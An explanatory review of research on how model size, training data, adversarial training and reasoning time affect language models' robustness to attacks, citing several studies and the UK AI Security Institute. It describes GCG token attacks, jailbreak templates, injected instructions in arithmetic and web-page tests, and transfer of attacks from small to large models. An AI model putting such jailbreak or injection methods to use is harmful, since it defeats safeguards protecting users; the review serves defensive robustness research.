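A language model with more parameters does not reliably resist attack better than a smaller one. But "larger" can also mean more training data, more safety or adversarial training, or more computation for each answer. Adversarial training has the clearest benefit, and larger models learn more from each round of it. More computation per answer helps when the rules are clear, but much less when they are open to interpretation. The effect of more training data is harder to establish because developers usually increase it together with the number of parameters.

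### More parameters

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) compares models of different sizes from two families. The Pythia models have 14 million to 12 billion parameters and were all trained on the same 300 billion tokens. The Qwen2.5 models in the study have 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters.

The researchers turned these models into classifiers by replacing the last layer and fine-tuning on 20,000 examples per task. This avoided the need to judge whether free-form replies were harmful. Four of the six tasks were to recognise spam, tell whether a film review is favourable, pick the more helpful of two chatbot conversations, and pick the more harmless of two. The other two, used only with Pythia models, were to check whether two passwords match and to say which of two words is longer.

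The attacks added a few tokens to a text without changing its correct label. The researchers counted only texts the model had classified correctly before the attack. Their main attack, GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), has full access to the model and uses gradients to choose the tokens.

The effect of size seemed to depend on the task. On film reviews, GCG fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam, however, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million, and on word lengths size made no apparent difference. Size seemed to help Qwen2.5 with film reviews and harmlessness, but not with spam.

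The researchers also sent harmful requests to Qwen2.5 models that had been through safety training. Every increase in size made these models harder to attack, which the researchers attribute to the safety training. This comparison is less even than the others because they counted only the requests a model had refused before any attack, so the models faced different sets. The smallest model had refused only 55.6% of the requests and the largest 98.1%.

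### More training data

The Pythia results don't show how the amount of data affects robustness, because every size was trained on the same amount. Qwen2.5 was trained on up to 18 trillion tokens, 60 times as many as Pythia, and its robustness varied less with size. Howe and colleagues suspect that this is partly because of the huge dataset, much of it written by larger models, and partly because of the narrower range of sizes. The two families differ in too many other ways for this comparison to isolate the effect of the data.

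For image classifiers, Howe and colleagues cite several studies in which more unlabelled data improved resistance to adversarial examples. The evidence for language models is less encouraging. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, write that more pretraining, without adversarial training, has brought limited gains if any. They cite a 2024 study by Ren and others in which models with more pretraining computation did worse on jailbreak tests. That is only a correlation, and it combines data with parameters. (More clean data also does little to dilute a planted backdoor.)

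### More adversarial training

Howe and colleagues then trained their classifiers in rounds. In each round they attacked 200 more texts, added the results to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from clean data. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Further rounds brought the rate below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on clean text usually stayed the same or improved, whereas adversarial training of image models usually lowers their accuracy on clean images.

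Larger models needed fewer rounds of training to reach a given level of robustness, but more computation in total, because each round took more. Suppose a small model needs 20 rounds at 1 unit of computation each, and a model ten times as large needs 5 rounds at 10 units each. The large model learns from a quarter as many examples but uses 50 units of computation instead of 20.

Developers rarely know which attack they will face, so the researchers also changed the attack after training. The models had learned to resist extra tokens at the end of a text. When the tokens appeared nine tenths of the way through instead, the larger Pythia models kept most of their resistance, while smaller ones improved slowly or stopped improving. When the tokens came at the beginning, no model reliably resisted them. But after training on random tokens, a weak attack, small models gained more resistance to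 the unfamiliar GCG attack than large ones did.

For images, *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* increased model size, data and adversarial training together. Zaremba and colleagues report that its best model had about a billion parameters and trained on about five billion examples. The model correctly classified 83.9% of unaltered ImageNet pictures and 71% under attack at ε = 4/255. Its accuracy under attack was more than 10 points higher than in earlier work, but the result cannot show which increase mattered most.

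### Which side's costs grow faster?

Attacking a larger model takes more computation even if the model is no more robust, because every step of the attack runs the model. Howe and colleagues therefore divide the computation used in an attack by the computation used to pretrain the same model. In the Pythia models, both amounts grow in proportion to the number of parameters, so a larger model doesn't have a higher ratio merely because of its size.

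Before adversarial training, an attack that used a millionth of the pretraining computation on each text fooled Pythia spam filters about half the time. A Pythia model would use that much computation to read roughly 900,000 tokens. After adversarial training that used 0.001% of the pretraining computation, about as much as attacking ten texts, the same attack succeeded less than 10% of the time.

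To compare how the two costs grow, they plotted the computation an attacker needs for a 2% success rate against the computation spent on adversarial training. Both axes were logarithmic, so that each doubling covers the same distance. If A is the attacker's cost, D is the defender's and the points lie on a straight line, then

A = c × Dˢ,

where c is a constant and s is the slope of the line. Doubling D multiplies A by 2ˢ. With a slope of 1, the attacker's cost doubles too. With an invented slope of 0.5, it rises by only 41%, and a developer who spends 100 times as much forces the attacker to spend only 10 times as much.

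On spam, the slope was below 1 for every size of Pythia model. If an attacker fools the filter with 2 texts in 100 and the developer then doubles the adversarial training, the attacker can regain that success rate with less than twice the computation per text. The slope was even less favourable to the defender when the attack differed from the one used in training.

A slope shows how quickly compute grows, but not whether the attacker or the developer uses more in total. The developer spends compute on the training once, while the attacker in these experiments spends it again on every text. On the other hand, an attacker who needs only one success may be willing to spend a great deal of compute on it. Howe and colleagues also found that the attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, and they suggest that defence could eventually take less compute than attack. For that to happen, the trend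 would have to continue well beyond 12 billion parameters.

### Success rates need a budget

Most tests report how often an attack succeeds within a fixed number of attempts. An invented example shows how this can mislead. Each attempt on model A has a 10% chance of success, whatever the request. Model B gives in to 30% of requests at the first attempt and never gives in to the rest. Every attempt costs 5 units of computation:

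| Budget per request | Attempts | Success against A (%) | Success against B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 units | 1 | 10 | 30 |
| 15 units | 3 | 27 | 30 |
| 20 units | 4 | 34 | 30 |
| 50 units | 10 | 65 | 30 |

Testers who measure correctly will rate A as more robust if they stop at 15 units and B if they continue to 20.

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, therefore plot the success rate against the average computation the attacker has used. They summarise each curve by the computation at which half the attacks have succeeded. They tested ten openly available models on 200 harmful requests, with at most ten steps per attack. One attack was GCG, one used fixed templates, and one had another language model revise the request after each failure. These are some of the results, with computation in trillions of arithmetic operations:

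| Model | GCG, computation to 50% | GCG, success in 10 steps (%) | Templates, computation to 50% | Templates, success in 10 steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 20.0 | 99 | 8.2 | 99 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 173.7 | 81 | 13.4 | 98 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 399.7 | 73 | 22.8 | 94 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | Not reached | 36 | 21.2 | 86 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion, extra safety training | 189.0 | 67 | 24.5 | 83 |

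From the smallest Qwen2.5 model to the largest, the compute needed to reach a 50% success rate rose 20-fold for GCG but only 2.8-fold for templates. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that size protects well against attacks that need a lot of compute and poorly against those that need little. The factor of 20 overstates the gain in robustness, though, because each GCG step takes nearly 15 times as much compute on the largest model. That model has about 15 times as many parameters, and most of GCG's compute goes to running the target. The success rates are better evidence, and they support the same conclusion more modestly. GCG's fell from 99% to 73%, while the templates' hardly changed.

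An attacker can avoid some of the computation needed to attack a large model by developing the attack on a small one. Token strings computed on the smallest Qwen2.5 model succeeded 15% of the time against the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. More computation did not help much after the first few steps.

The two Qwen3 models with 4 billion parameters are a real example of a ranking that reverses as the attack budget grows. When a language model revised the requests, the ordinary version resisted better at small budgets, and the version with extra safety training resisted better at larger ones. After ten steps, the attack had succeeded 98% of the time against the ordinary version and 75% against the safety-trained one. GCG, however, succeeded more often against the safety-trained version than against the ordinary one at every budget. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the safety training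 covered attacks in natural language but not GCG's odd strings of tokens.

Later training can also weaken earlier safety training. The researchers tested Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, after each stage of its post-training. Attack templates succeeded every time against the pretrained model and 50% of the time after it was trained on example conversations. The rate rose to 67% after preference training and 90% after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. A developer who tested the model only partway through post-training would have underestimated how vulnerable the released model was.

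"Not reached" in the table means only that ten steps were too few. In another test of a model protected by a filter, Chen, Wei and colleagues raised an attack's success rate from 88.0% to 99.3% by allowing 500 steps instead of 100.

### More time to reason

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and their developers can control the amount of reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether more reasoning made two of the company's models, o1-preview and o1-mini, harder to attack. They did no adversarial training for the tasks they studied.

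In one set of tests, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage, which the attacker controlled. The attacker wanted the model to answer 42, the right answer plus one, or seven times the right answer. At any given attack strength, the attacker's success rate tended towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. The same happened in most tests where a web page contained an instruction to output a particular word. In some of the arithmetic tests, the attacker's success rate rose before it fell, apparently because a model that had hardly reasoned could not carry out the attacker's calculation either.

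When models were asked for harmful information, more reasoning improved their scores on a fixed collection of 35 known jailbreaks. But another language model searching for new prompts usually succeeded within a few attempts, however long the target reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this more to the test than to the model, because many of the replies counted as failures gave general information, which OpenAI's policy may allow. They argue that more reasoning helps a model apply a clear policy but doesn't settle what an unclear one means.

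Forty people also tried to make o1-preview break its rules, without knowing how much reasoning it was using:

| Level of reasoning | 1 (least) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (most) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Success of prompts found at other levels (%) | 36 | 30 | 21 | 20 | 19 |

The highest level roughly doubled the effort compared with the lowest, but the three levels between them were about the same. The bottom row comes from 80 prompts per level, so the top three levels differ by only about one prompt each. The benefit is much smaller than in arithmetic, where attacks could fail almost completely.

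More reasoning also helped a version of o1 classify images that other researchers had altered to fool Google's Bard. It improved accuracy on the unaltered images too, so some of the gain may have come from generally better recognition. Nobody had adapted the images to fool o1, and an attack designed for o1 might have caused more errors.

Except at the lowest level, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases where the model reasoned longest than in typical cases. Zaremba and colleagues think the model sometimes gets stuck in unproductive loops. They warn that attackers could cause this deliberately or try to make a model reason less.

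*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found that smaller open models, including versions of DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3, can also benefit from longer reasoning. But if the attacker can see the intermediate steps, more reasoning makes the models less robust. One possible reason is that each extra step is another chance to reveal something the developer wants to withhold. If that chance is 1% per step and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% after 10 steps and 63% after 100.

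Reasoning seems to work best in combination with other defences. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that reasoning added more robustness to models that were already fairly robust, for example from adversarial training. The number of parameters did not explain the results. The paper's hypothesis is that reasoning helps a model resist an attack more easily when the parts of the attacked input resemble its training data.

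### How much effort do deployed safeguards withstand?

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested leading companies' systems since November 2023. Its measurements are a check on the companies' own results, although it also works with them to improve their safeguards. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, AISI reported that it had found universal jailbreaks, which override safeguards across a range of harmful requests, in every system it tested.

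For requests related to biological misuse, an expert took 40 times as long to find such a jailbreak for one system as for another released six months earlier. Computer Weekly reports a similar increase, from minutes to several hours over several generations of models. The increase applies only to certain models and kinds of request, and the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* notes that protection still varies between companies.

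These figures cannot show that larger models are safer, because AISI tested complete systems, whose safeguards can improve without any change in the model's size. The 40-fold comparison covers systems from 2024 and 2025, not those released in 2026. The hours measure the time needed to find a universal jailbreak. Once someone shares it, others can use it in minutes, until the developer blocks it.
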